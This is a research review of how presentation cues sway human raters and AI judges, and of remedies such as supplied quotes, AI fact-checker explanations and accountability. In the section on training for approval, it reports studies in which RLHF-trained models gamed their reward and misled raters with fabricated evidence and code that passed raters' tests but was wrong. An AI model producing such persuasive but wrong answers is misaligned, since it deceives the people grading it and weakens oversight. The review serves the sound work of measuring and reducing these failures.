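# Interventions that reduce graders' reliance on presentation when judging correctness

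## What goes wrong when presentation sways a grader, and how a remedy is measured

Developers of AI models need to know how often the models' answers are right. For many questions, a *grader* has to read the answers and decide whether they are right. The grader can be a person (a rater) or another AI model (a judge). Some of the mistakes graders make follow a pattern. For example, a grader can judge a long, tidily formatted, confident answer with references differently from a plain answer with the same content.

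Researchers have tried many remedies, including giving raters the source text and replacing the grader with a program test. It is hard to tell which of them work, because a grader can become stricter without getting better at separating right answers from wrong ones, and a gain on a fixed set of answers can disappear once a developer trains a model to score well with the corrected grader.

### Who grades, and why the verdict matters

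*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compares two common forms of grading. In the first, the grader marks each answer separately as correct or incorrect, sometimes using an answer key. In the second, called *pairwise comparison*, the grader picks the better of two answers to the same question, and the developer reports how often each model wins. The better answer may still be wrong.

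People can do either job, and so can a *language-model judge*, which is a language model prompted with the question, the answer or answers, and an instruction to grade. Judges are cheap and quick. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, ran five judges from 2026 on pairwise comparisons and paid between $0.31 and $7.28 per thousand verdicts. Each verdict took roughly three to six seconds.

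In evaluation, a developer publishes the share of answers that the grader accepts as the model's accuracy, so any consistent grading error affects the published figure. Grading errors do more damage in training, where the usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The developer collects human verdicts on a large set of answers, often as pairwise comparisons, and trains a *reward model* to imitate them. A reward model is typically a language model that returns a single score instead of text. The developer then adjusts the answering model over many rounds so that its answers score higher. The reward model replaces the human raters in these rounds because asking a person about every answer would cost too much, but it also reproduces the raters' weaknesses.

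*Optimization against a grader* covers this procedure and simpler ones, such as generating a hundred answers and keeping the one with the best score. It exploits any error the grader makes consistently. If a reward model scores every bulleted answer slightly too high, the trained model learns to produce more bullets. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the score usually keeps climbing while the quality of the answers levels off and eventually declines. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains part of the reason. Training shifts the model towards answers that were rare or absent in the reward model's training data, and good accuracy on the old answers does not guarantee good accuracy on the new ones.

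### Surface cues

A *surface cue* is a feature of presentation that can change without affecting whether the answer is correct. Researchers most often test length, formatting (headers, bullet points, bold type), confident or emotional tone, citations, the supposed author's name and, in pairwise comparisons, which answer comes first.

To isolate the effect of a cue, an experimenter changes the presentation and keeps the content the same. In the worked example in *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), every variant says the answer is option B, a forest, but the length, tone, citations or supposed source change. Some variants only add a fixed phrase. Others require a language model to rewrite the text, which might also make the answer worse, but a human check of these rewrites found no measurable change in perceived quality.

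In *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) delete a feature from an answer, leave the rest of the text unchanged, and record how far the reward model's score falls. Over 18,537 answers, removing headers, bold type and list markers together lowered the score by 0.485 standard deviations, though the wording stayed the same.

The set of cues that sway judges has changed with newer models. In tests by Lukassen and colleagues, swapping the order of two answers changed 37% and 21% of verdicts, beyond chance, for the two judges from 2024, and at most 6% for any judge from 2026. The effects of emotional tone and citations had not weakened. Padding still affected verdicts, but GPT-3.5 Turbo favored padded answers, whereas the 2026 judges mark them down.

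Presentation cues can still be useful. A citation can lead to a page that settles the matter, and a longer answer may cover a case that a shorter one omits. A hurried grader who goes by length may well do better than one who guesses. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) describes such features as partly informative about quality and correlated with one another, so correcting for one can shift reliance to another. Cues mislead graders when they are no longer linked to correctness, and optimization tends to weaken that link because padding an answer is usually easier than getting it right.

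### Training for approval

In a deliberately crude experiment, Sahoo and Shenk (2026, *Better Call Reward*) trained Qwen3-8B, an open language model, on yes-or-no legal questions and rewarded it only for citations, legal jargon and length. The average response grew from 107 to 193 words, citations rose about tenfold, and the share of questions answered correctly fell from 50% to 7%. The share fell largely because most responses hit the 256-token limit (a token is a word or part of a word) before reaching an answer. No grader read the responses during training, so the experiment shows how readily a model learns to produce rewarded cues, but it doesn't test whether those cues sway people.

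Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied that second question with real raters in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, which appeared at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2025. They chose two tasks with *gold labels*, verdicts that the experimenters treat as true. In the reading task, a model picks one of two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argues for its choice. The gold labels for this task come from several people who read without a time limit. In the programming task, a model writes a Python program, which counts as correct if it passes all the tests supplied with the problem, 34 on average.

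They trained the reading model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model learned to imitate human verdicts on arguments from the same task, and the other learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' replies. For programming, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests. This was close to what raters did in a pilot, where they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

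People then graded answers to 250 questions per task. Thirty-five raters had three minutes for each reading question, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests. Raters didn't know whether an answer came from before or after training, and they earned more for correct verdicts. In all three setups, approval rose after training while correctness barely changed. The last column below gives *false acceptance*, the share of wrong answers that raters marked as correct, on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

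| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate | False acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on the same task | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The raters kept up their effort, using their full three minutes on the reading questions and spending slightly longer on programs from the trained model than on those from before its training. From the raters' comments, Wen and colleagues concluded that the trained reading model fabricated more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for its choice. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and its faulty programs often passed every test a rater thought of. When the experimenters rewarded actual correctness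 instead, correctness rose and false acceptance grew much less.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the code for the reading experiment shortened the stories given to the models. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86 to 88% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models received no story, so they could not reward correctness and could respond only to how plausible an argument sounded.

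Chandna and colleagues first reproduced the original training result with the Chatbot Arena reward: the score rose while accuracy fell slightly. They then gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which accepts longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original training it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%. They could not determine exactly which change caused the improvement. When they shortened the stories again but kept the newer model and prompts, accuracy stayed near chance, but the score no longer rose at the expense of accuracy.

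The critique also has gaps, since it corrected only one of three setups and used no human raters. It found that about a third of the problem descriptions in the programming task were cut off, but it did not retrain the model for that task. Wen and colleagues responded that the limited information was part of the design, because human evaluation also works with limited information.

The surviving finding is narrower than the original title. Raters did accept far more wrong answers from the trained models, and no bug in the training code changes that measurement. The claim that ordinary RLHF produces such models is much weaker, because the reading task made correct answers nearly impossible but still rewarded answers that sounded correct. Chandna and colleagues doubt that these experiments show how strong the incentive to mislead is, though they do not dispute that optimizing for human feedback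 creates one. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides separate evidence in the same direction as the original paper. In its experiment, RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating by 48%, to more than 80%, and made empty rhetoric and unverified claims more common. That experiment counted kinds of misleading language, though, and an increase in those does not show that raters accepted more wrong answers.

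### Three measures

False acceptance alone is a poor measure of a grader, since a grader who rejects everything has none. The remedy has to be judged by two further quantities. *Discrimination* is how much more often the grader accepts correct answers than wrong ones:

discrimination = P(accept | correct) − P(accept | wrong)

Statisticians know this quantity as Youden's J, and Fiedler uses it to decide when a judge's results deserve trust. The *presentation gap* is the change in the acceptance rate when only surface cues change:

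presentation gap = P(accept | polished) − P(accept | plain), with the content held fixed

An invented example shows how the measures can give different results. Suppose a grader accepts 90% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones when they are polished, but 70% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones when the same answers are plain. A warning to be suspicious then lowers all four rates by 20 percentage points. The last row shows a remedy that works.

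| Invented grader | Polished: correct / wrong | Plain: correct / wrong | Discrimination | Presentation gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any remedy | 90% / 60% | 70% / 40% | 30 points | 20 points |
| General suspicion | 70% / 40% | 50% / 20% | 30 points | 20 points |
| Working remedy | 85% / 30% | 85% / 30% | 55 points | 0 |

Suspicion cuts false acceptance by 20 points in both styles, so an experimenter who looked only at wrong answers would report a success, even though the grader is no better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. Plain accuracy does not reveal this either, because it depends on the share of answers that are correct. If only a fifth of the polished answers are correct, suspicion raises the grader's accuracy on them from 50% to 62%, but if four fifths are correct, it lowers accuracy from 80% to 68%.

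The same invented grader shows why closing the gap is not enough. If 80% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones are polished, as might happen if careful authors also format well, the grader accepts 86% of correct answers and 44% of wrong ones. That is a discrimination of 42 points, 12 of which come from the polish. A remedy that only hid the polish would lose those 12 points. If a model is then trained against the unchanged grader until every answer is polished, discrimination falls to 30 points and false acceptance rises from 44% to 60%.

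Discrimination also determines how much a published score can be trusted. If a model's true accuracy is θ, the share of its answers that the grader accepts is P(accept | wrong) + θ × discrimination. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) illustrates the resulting bias with a grader that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. A model that is right half the time would score 60% with that grader. A true difference of 10 points between two models would shrink to 6, provided the grader has the same error rates on both.

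That condition often doesn't hold. Fiedler had Mistral Large grade biology answers from two other models. Its discrimination was 38 points on Qwen 2.5 7B's answers and 9 points (statistically indistinguishable from zero) on Gemma 3 12B's. A discrimination figure therefore depends on both the grader and the answers being graded.

Wen and colleagues report error rates instead of discrimination, but when half the answers are correct, discrimination equals one minus twice the error rate. About half were correct in the Chatbot Arena setup, so the raters' discrimination on these arguments fell from roughly 18 points, which was already poor, to roughly 4 after the model's training, which is close to useless.

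### What to ask of a remedy

To test whether a grader has become better at telling correct answers from wrong ones, an experimenter has to put the cue on both. Lukassen and colleagues attached invented citations to answers and tested typed decision models, which are judges that return a probability for each possible verdict without writing any text. The typical model's accuracy rose from 66% to 81% when the citation was on the worse answer, but dropped to 41% when it was on the better answer. These judges were avoiding citations, so a test that placed citations only on worse answers would have recorded an improvement.

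A remedy may take more of a rater's time, use more computing time, or make the grader so strict that it rejects correct answers it would have accepted before. Wen and colleagues paid $1.50 to $3 for each three-minute reading verdict, hundreds of times the price of a verdict from even the most expensive judge in the comparison above. A remedy that doubles the work therefore adds a trivial expense when the grader is a judge, but may be unaffordable with a panel of raters.

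Few experiments test whether a remedy's gain survives optimization against the grader, since each test requires training a model. The length of the training also matters. Wang and colleagues edited a reward model in several ways, trained models against each version, and measured how far the reward model's scores exceeded those of stronger judges. Their forecast, made before training, ranked the edits almost perfectly over the first 30 training steps, with a rank correlation of 0.94. By step 200, the order of the real upgrades to the reward model still held, but the order of the edits planted for the experiment had reversed, so a developer who picked a remedy after a short trial could have picked the worst one.

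## Experiments that give human raters quotes, search results or AI explanations

In Wen and colleagues' reading task, raters had three minutes to check an argument against a passage of about 5,000 tokens. A developer can help such raters by putting the sentence that settles the question next to the answer, or by having a second AI explain whether the answer is right. Raters who can check the content should need to rely less on length or tone.

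That last step is an inference. The experiments below measure how often raters reach the right verdict with different kinds of help. None of them changed only an answer's presentation, so none measures a presentation gap.

### GopherCite and the verbatim quote

GopherCite, an early version of this remedy, is a 280-billion-parameter DeepMind language model that backs up each answer with a quotation from a web page. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) had the model write a short claim, the source's title and a quotation as a single string, separated by special markers. The system sends the question to Google Search, shows the model the resulting pages, generates several answers and keeps the one that a reward model scores highest.

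Language models can garble quotations. After a brief round of training on good examples, GopherCite copied its quotes exactly about 75% of the time, and a technique called constrained sampling prevents the remaining errors. GopherCite writes one token at a time and can choose any token in its vocabulary while writing a claim. Once it writes the marker that opens a quotation, the program allows only tokens that continue an unbroken run of text from the retrieved pages, until the model closes the quotation. This guarantees that the quoted words appear in the source, but not that the source is reliable or that the quote represents it fairly.

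Raters judged whether each answer was *plausible*, meaning a reasonable, on-topic reply to the question, and whether it was *supported*, meaning its quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true without any outside information. They found 80% of the best system's answers both plausible and supported on 115 short factual questions, and 67% on 121 questions that called for an explanation. Automatic citation checkers, which a later section covers, make a similar judgment about support.

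For the short factual questions and all of the training data, the researchers chose raters who agreed with them. The researchers graded 20 pairs of answers, gave the same pairs to 100 crowdworkers, and kept the 24 who matched their judgments at least 85% of the time. Further rounds brought the pool to 113. For the questions that called for an explanation, they used other raters, screened with a few easy test questions. Selecting raters for agreement makes ratings more consistent, but it also favors people who overlook the same things the researchers do.

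Menick and colleagues argue that quotes make checking faster and easier, but they never tested this by changing only whether raters saw quotes. GopherCite therefore provides no estimate of how much quotes improve raters' accuracy. In the closest comparison, two groups of raters graded the same answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite false answers. Raters who saw the quotes judged 59.3% of the answers plausible and supported. Raters who saw no quotes but had a key of trusted correct and incorrect answers judged only 22.4% true. So at least 36.9% of the answers were judged plausible and supported by the first group but not true by the second.

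When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite replied "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. Menick and colleagues attribute part of the problem to requiring answers to be backed by quotes. Few pages state that Red Bull does not cause wings to grow, so a true answer has little to quote. They also warn about cherry-picking, such as citing one study and omitting the failed replications. Optimization could make this worse because GopherCite's reward model was given only the quote the system had chosen, without the rest of the page, so a one-sided quote could score as well as a fair one.

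### Passages compared with explanations

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, did compare people with and without help. They asked 80 crowdworkers to judge whether claims were true or false. The claims came from FoolMeTwice, a collection of statements that people wrote from Wikipedia articles in order to fool other readers, and half of them were true. Each participant judged 20 claims in one of five conditions:

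- the claim alone
- the ten most relevant Wikipedia paragraphs
- an explanation from ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), including its verdict
- two ChatGPT explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false
- the paragraphs together with the single explanation

Participants judged 59% of claims correctly when they saw only the claim, 73% with passages and 74% with a ChatGPT explanation. Since half the claims were true, those figures correspond to discrimination of 18, 46 and 48 points. Participants took 1.01 minutes per claim with explanations and 2.53 with passages. However, ChatGPT's own verdicts were right for 78% of the claims, so participants who read its explanations would have been slightly more accurate if they had copied its verdicts.

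Splitting the results by whether the single explanation reached the right verdict gives a different picture:

| Help given | Accuracy when the explanation was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

The 35% is a clear case of *over-reliance*, which means following an AI aid when it is wrong and so doing worse than without it. Over-reliance also makes average accuracy depend on how often the AI is right. If the accuracies in each column held steady, explanations would help raters more than passages only when the AI was right more than about 70% of the time. ChatGPT was right more often than that on these claims, but a weaker checker would not be.

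Participants often wrote that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages. Those who resisted a wrong explanation most often did so because it contradicted itself. For example, one explanation rejected the claim that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, then stated that he died in Massachusetts and was buried in the Bronx.

Showing both sides removed the over-reliance but lowered accuracy by 14 points when the single explanation would have been right. ChatGPT could write convincing explanations for false claims. For example, its explanation supporting the claim that Joe Torre ranks third in wins among baseball managers repeated the false ranking as if Wikipedia confirmed it, although Torre ranks fifth. Raters took longest, at 2.7 minutes per claim, when they saw passages alongside the single explanation, and their accuracy was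 still only 43% when the explanation was wrong. With 16 people in each group, the smaller differences in the table could easily be due to chance.

A larger and more recent experiment found the same problem, although its average results looked reassuring. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had 162 people check details that an AI had extracted from three articles about threatened animals. On average, 30% of the details were wrong, and the researchers matched their format and level of detail to the correct ones. One group had the full article, another had the three most relevant paragraphs, and the third had an explanation from GPT-OSS 20B, an open language model. The groups' accuracy did not differ significantly, but their acceptance rates did. Because the share of wrong details is fixed, the approximate false acceptance and discrimination shown here can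 be calculated from accuracy and acceptance rates.

| Help given | Accuracy | Details accepted | False acceptance (calculated) | Discrimination (calculated) | Seconds per correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 85.7% | 71.5% | 26% | 65 points | 45.8 |
| Three paragraphs | 83.1% | 64.7% | 19% | 65 points | 33.0 |
| AI explanation | 80.8% | 86.5% | 60% | 39 points | 25.4 |

People who saw an explanation accepted nearly every correct detail, which kept their accuracy up, but they also accepted more than half of the wrong ones. With the three paragraphs, people told correct details from wrong ones as well as they did with the full article, and took over a quarter less time.

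The setup was unfavorable to explanations. Irons and colleagues instructed the model to justify each detail, right or wrong, though it sometimes objected anyway. They told participants that a different AI would check each detail and explain whether it was correct. A checker free to disagree would presumably mislead people less often. The kind of help made little difference for simple facts, such as where a study took place. Explanations hurt accuracy on lists and summaries, where checking means combining several parts of the article. Participants judged these most accurately when they had the full article.

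### Taking an AI fact-checker apart

An AI explanation usually bundles evidence, reasoning and a verdict, so these two experiments can't show which part misleads people. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind separated the parts in *Human-AI Complementarity*. They took 1,918 sentences from Gemini's replies to users. Each sentence's gold label came from a majority of three raters trained in fact-checking.

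They then trained a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro as a fact-checker. It splits a sentence into factual claims, searches the web, copies useful quotes, reasons about each claim and gives a verdict on the whole sentence. They ran it 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs and took the majority verdict. Their confidence score was the share of the remaining outputs that agreed with the majority.

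The AI fact-checker was right on 87.7% of the sentences, while individual crowdworkers without its help were right on 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker's confidence was 62% or lower, a majority vote of unaided raters was more accurate than the fact-checker (71.3% against 60.5%). Using the human vote on those sentences and the AI verdict on the rest raised accuracy on the full set to 89.3%.

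Jain and colleagues tested whether the fact-checker could still help people with the sentences that were hardest for it. They ran ten conditions with different participants, about 72 in each. Raters in one condition worked without the fact-checker. In two others, they saw only its search results, or the search results with selected quotes. Six more conditions varied whether raters saw the reasoning (along with the quotes), the verdicts and the confidence score. In the last condition, raters saw two full outputs that argued for opposite verdicts, as in a one-round debate. Raters in every condition could do their own research online, so the unaided group is a stronger baseline than Si and colleagues' participants, who had only the claim.

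Search results with quotes were the only form of help that significantly improved overall accuracy. The table compares them with no help and with a fuller display. The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row and the fact-checker's own accuracy.

| Help given | All 280 sentences | AI verdict right | AI verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotes | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
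| Search results, quotes, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

Showing raters reasoning and verdicts moved them towards the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, and the gains and losses nearly canceled out. Showing only the quotes helped when the fact-checker was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Jain and colleagues suggest that the quotes may have been sound even when the fact-checker drew the wrong conclusion from them.

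Showing raters only a verdict lowered their accuracy when the verdict was wrong, but the drop was not statistically significant. It became significant when either a confidence score or the reasoning was added. The debate caused no over-reliance but didn't help either, with overall accuracy at 64.9%. It was also twice as long to read as the next-longest display, and raters may have skipped it.

Raters relied too much on the AI fact-checker even though the tutorial and the display both warned that it could be wrong. They still did so when Jain and colleagues offered to double the hourly pay of raters who got at least 80% right. On the sentences that the AI got wrong, the bonus raised unaided raters' accuracy from 61.4% to 67.1%, but raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts were still misled. With the bonus, raters who had quotes scored only 3.5 points higher than unaided raters, and the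 difference was no longer significant.

Jain and colleagues got their best overall result by collecting enough extra ratings with search results and quotes to take majority votes. Using these votes on the 280 uncertain sentences and the AI's verdicts on the rest gave 91.3% accuracy on the full set, compared with 89.3% when the raters had no help. Practice may explain part of this gain, as Jain and colleagues acknowledge, because the unaided votes came from the first wave of the study and the aided votes came from a later wave open to everyone who had already taken part. They also chose the 62% cutoff using the same sentences on which they report the results, so both combined scores may be slightly too high.

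### Practice and working time

A final wave, again from the same pool of raters, showed how much practice could matter. Unaided accuracy on the full set rose from 75.1% in the first wave to 82.7%. On the 280 uncertain sentences it reached 74.1%, slightly higher than less practiced raters had achieved with quotes. Quotes now made no significant difference, and the full display with verdicts and a confidence score lowered accuracy on the uncertain sentences to 70.0%. The combined system scored 90.3% with unaided raters and 90.5% with raters who had quotes.

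A likely reason is that quotes replace a search. A novice who searches badly benefits from being given a good source, but a practiced rater would probably have found one anyway. Raters still tend to follow the AI's verdict, and doing so lowers their accuracy more as they become better than the AI on the sentences in question. This explanation fits the results, but Jain and colleagues did not test it directly. They compared averages between waves, so weaker raters may have dropped out. People could also join several conditions in the final wave, and some unaided raters may have learned from the fact-checker's searches in an earlier session. If practice is the explanation, rater training (the subject of a later section) could provide some of the same benefit as the quotes.

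The number of ratings per hour fell by almost half over the course of the study, which might suggest that help makes raters much slower. The waves differed too much to support that conclusion:

| Wave | Sentences | Help given | Ratings per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | All 1,918 | None | 25.2 |
| Ten conditions | The 611 with AI confidence up to 75% | Nine aided groups, one unaided | 14.2 |
| Extra ratings for the combined system | The same 611 | Search results and quotes | 14.8 |
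| Final | All 1,918 | Three aided groups, one unaided | 13.0 |

The first wave included many easy sentences and no AI output to read. The next two concentrated on sentences where the fact-checker was unsure. The final wave returned to the full set, but with more experienced raters and mostly with help. Only the ten conditions can be compared fairly, because they ran at the same time on the same sentences. Among them, every form of help increased the average time per sentence, search results alone most of all. Explanations saved time in Si and colleagues' experiment because the alternative was to read ten paragraphs, whereas Jain and colleagues' unaided raters had no set reading and could stop searching whenever they liked.

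### A study in which explanations did not add to over-reliance

One recent experiment seems to contradict the others. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, gave 208 people eight claims each from professional fact-checking sites, such as the claim that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. Every participant saw a verdict and a certainty percentage from Qwen2.5-14B, a mid-sized open model, and could open two evidence documents in the same window. One group also received an explanation of the verdict, another received an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, and a control group received only a sentence restating the verdict and the percentage.

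The researchers chose the claims so that half of the AI's verdicts were wrong. Participants used 39.5% of the wrong verdicts when they had an explanation of the verdict, 32.1% when they had an explanation of the certainty and 35.5% when they had neither. These differences were not significant. Explanations also didn't make people noticeably better at telling good advice from bad, since the gap between their use of right and wrong verdicts was 37 to 39 points in all three groups.

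Much of the apparent conflict comes from the choice of comparison group. Warren and colleagues define over-reliance as using a wrong AI prediction, and all of their participants saw the prediction, so their experiment measures the effect of adding an explanation to a verdict. Jain and colleagues compared raters who saw reasoning and a verdict with raters who saw no AI output. If the verdict and the certainty score cause some of the harm to raters' judgment, as Jain and colleagues' results suggest, then they also affected Warren and colleagues' control group.

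The participants also had a different decision to make. In early trials, people judged whether each claim was true or false, and they tended to read the evidence and ignore the AI, so Warren and colleagues added a five-minute limit and changed the options to "Use AI prediction" and "Do more research". Participants who were in doubt could therefore avoid judging the claim, which Si and colleagues' participants couldn't do. Someone who always chose "Do more research" would never count as over-relying, even though they would never identify an error.

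Access to the evidence probably helped too. Of all participants, 64% opened both documents for every claim, whereas only 10 to 28% of people clicked through in earlier studies of AI answers with links to outside pages. The explanations cited particular passages, so readers could compare the two, and several participants reported spotting faulty logic that way. In Irons and colleagues' experiment, the people who had misled themselves with explanations had no article to open. But access to sources can't be the full explanation, because Jain and colleagues' raters had quotes, links and the open web and still followed wrong verdicts. Explanations also reduced checking. In the control group, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the groups that received explanations.

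The AI was also less persuasive in some respects. It was wrong half the time, compared with 22% for ChatGPT in Si and colleagues' experiment, and it often displayed a certainty below 50%, which made participants less willing to use its verdict. Each person saw only four wrong verdicts, and Warren and colleagues planned the sample size to detect medium-sized effects, so the four-point rise among people who read an explanation of the verdict could be noise or a small real effect. Their experiment had no group that saw the evidence documents without a verdict, so it can't show whether the AI's advice helped at all.

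## Experiments that require raters to justify their verdicts

Jain and colleagues offered raters a bonus for accuracy, but raters still made errors by following the AI's reasoning and verdicts. A bonus rewards correct verdicts but gives raters no method for reaching them. A developer can instead change the procedure by requiring raters to explain each verdict, quote the passage it is based on, or record their own answer before they see any AI advice.

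The case for asking raters for reasons comes from research on persuasion. Psychologists distinguish *systematic processing*, in which readers weigh the content of a message, from *heuristic processing*, in which they rely on an easy cue such as the writer's credentials. According to Chaiken and Ledgerwood (2012), people process a message systematically only if they are both able and motivated to do so. Raters who expect to defend a verdict have a motive to read closely, because good formatting is a poor defense of a verdict on correctness. But the requirement doesn't make them more able to read closely. Wen and colleagues' raters were already using their full three minutes on each long passage, and writing reasons would have left them less time to read.

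### Expecting to discuss a message

In the classic experiment, reported in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing* (Chaiken, 1980), students read an interview with a university administrator who argued either that people should sleep much less than eight hours or that the university should switch to trimesters. The administrator praised undergraduates in some versions and insulted them in others, and gave either six arguments or two. Some students expected to discuss the topic they had just read about at a second session, and the rest expected to discuss a different one. The second session never took place.

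The table shows how far the 183 students in the analysis moved towards the administrator's position on a 15-point scale, compared with students who had read about the other topic.

| Topic students expected to discuss | Arguments | Likable administrator | Unlikable administrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one they read about | Six | 2.79 | 3.28 |
| The one they read about | Two | 2.20 | 0.48 |
| A different one | Six | 3.16 | 1.41 |
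| A different one | Two | 1.98 | 0.95 |

Among students who expected to discuss a different topic, the likable administrator shifted opinions by 1.4 points more than the unlikable one, a significant difference. Among those who expected to discuss what they had read, the difference was 0.6 points and not significant. These students also spent longer reading and recalled more of the arguments.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a significant effect in one group and a nonsignificant effect in another do not show that the groups differ. Chaiken's direct test of that difference gave p = 0.25. Likability also seems to have lost its influence only when there were six arguments. With two arguments, students who expected to discuss the topic still moved 1.7 points further for the likable administrator. That could be chance, since each cell had only 20 to 26 students, but it would make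 sense if people rely on a cue when the content gives them little to evaluate.

Chaiken's second experiment, with 80 students, did find a significant difference between more and less involved readers. However, it varied involvement by changing how soon the trimester plan might take effect, and no one expected a discussion. It also always paired the likable speaker with one argument and the unlikable speaker with five, so it can't separate the effect of likability from that of the number of arguments.

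Neither experiment had a gold label. Students who gave more weight to six arguments than to two may have been responding to length, a surface cue. *Heuristic processing can bias systematic processing* (1994) comes closer to the grading problem because it varied the strength of the arguments. Only the source's credibility affected readers' attitudes when the task seemed unimportant, and only the content did when the task seemed important and the message was unambiguous. The title refers to the possibility that a cue can bias even a careful reading. Ambiguous messages are the most susceptible to this bias, and answers that a rater can't easily check are often ambiguous to the rater.

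### When accountability helps

Psychologists define *accountability* as the expectation that one may have to justify one's judgments to others. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews research on when accountability weakens a bias, amplifies it or has no effect. *Reimagining accountability in K–12 education* (Gill, Lerner and Meosky, 2016) revisits that review and lists four things that make people feel accountable: being watched, having their name on the work, having to give reasons, and facing consequences that depend on an evaluation.

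Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment. Accountability helps when it starts before people make up their minds and they must answer to an audience that they respect but whose views they don't know. People who know the audience's views can just agree with them, and people who have already committed themselves tend to defend what they said. When they can do neither, they start looking for objections to their own view, which Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, call "preemptive self-criticism". In Tetlock's earlier experiments, this kind of accountability stopped people from giving too much weight to the evidence they read first and made their confidence more realistic.

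In a grading task, meeting these conditions would mean telling raters before they read the answer that they will have to justify their verdict, and not telling them which model the developer hopes will win.

It also matters what people have to account for. *Process accountability* means explaining how one reached a judgment, and *outcome accountability* means answering for whether it was right. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) describes an experiment by Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996) in which the process group expected an interview about their methods, whereas the outcome group could earn money for accuracy. The process group's probability judgments were better calibrated, meaning that they more closely matched how often the events occurred. However, a grader can become better calibrated without getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

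Patil and colleagues also doubt that such comparisons apply to ordinary workplaces. An interview about someone's reasoning can convey respect for their opinion, while a bonus for correct answers may not, so tone could explain part of the difference. Participants also usually didn't know what the interviewer would count as good reasoning, whereas employees often do and may follow the approved procedure even when it is a bad one. A rater with a detailed grading guide could likewise justify every verdict by citing the guide.

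The benefit also depends on the task. In three experiments, de Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga (*The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, 2011) found that process accountability beat outcome accountability when people could weigh each piece of information separately, but not when they had to judge the pieces in combination. Grading a long derivation is closer to the second, harder case, because one false step can invalidate several otherwise correct ones. *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use* found no benefit.

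### When reasons make judgments worse

Tetlock and Boettger found that accountability made a bias worse even under the conditions that are supposed to make it work. They asked students to predict the grade average of Robert, a student who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. Some participants also read facts that at least 80% of people in a pretest had rated useless for predicting grades, such as that Robert played tennis a few times a month. Others read facts that supported or contradicted the impression given by his study hours. Before reading about Robert, the accountable participants learned that they would have to explain in a taped interview how they formed their impressions. The others learned that their answers were confidential.

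The table gives the average distance between the predicted grade and 3.0, the university's average. A larger distance means the participant drew a stronger conclusion.

| Information about Robert | Not accountable | Accountable |
|---|---|---|
| Study hours only | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Study hours and useless facts | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| Study hours and contradictory facts | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Study hours and supporting facts | 0.67 | 0.78 |

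Useless facts weakened everyone's predictions, but had a much larger effect on accountable participants, who responded to them almost as strongly as to facts that contradicted the study hours. When the extra facts supported an extreme prediction, accountable participants made more extreme predictions than the others, so caution alone doesn't explain their behavior. The same thing happened when participants judged how likely a therapy patient was to be a child abuser.

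Participants' notes suggest how this happened. One took Robert's cheerfulness as a sign that he was superficial and so would get poor grades. Another reasoned that someone who plays sports has plenty of energy and should do well. Participants may have assumed that the experimenters included these facts for a reason, although the instructions warned that the information might not be useful.

Accountability might therefore increase the effect of presentation. If an answer includes an impressive but irrelevant citation, a rater who has to explain the verdict can write "well sourced". The likability of Chaiken's administrator gave students little they could repeat in a discussion, which may be why the results differ in direction. If so, asking for reasons would reduce raters' reliance on cues that are embarrassing to mention, such as bold type, but increase their reliance on cues that sound like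 evidence. No experiment described here tested that prediction.

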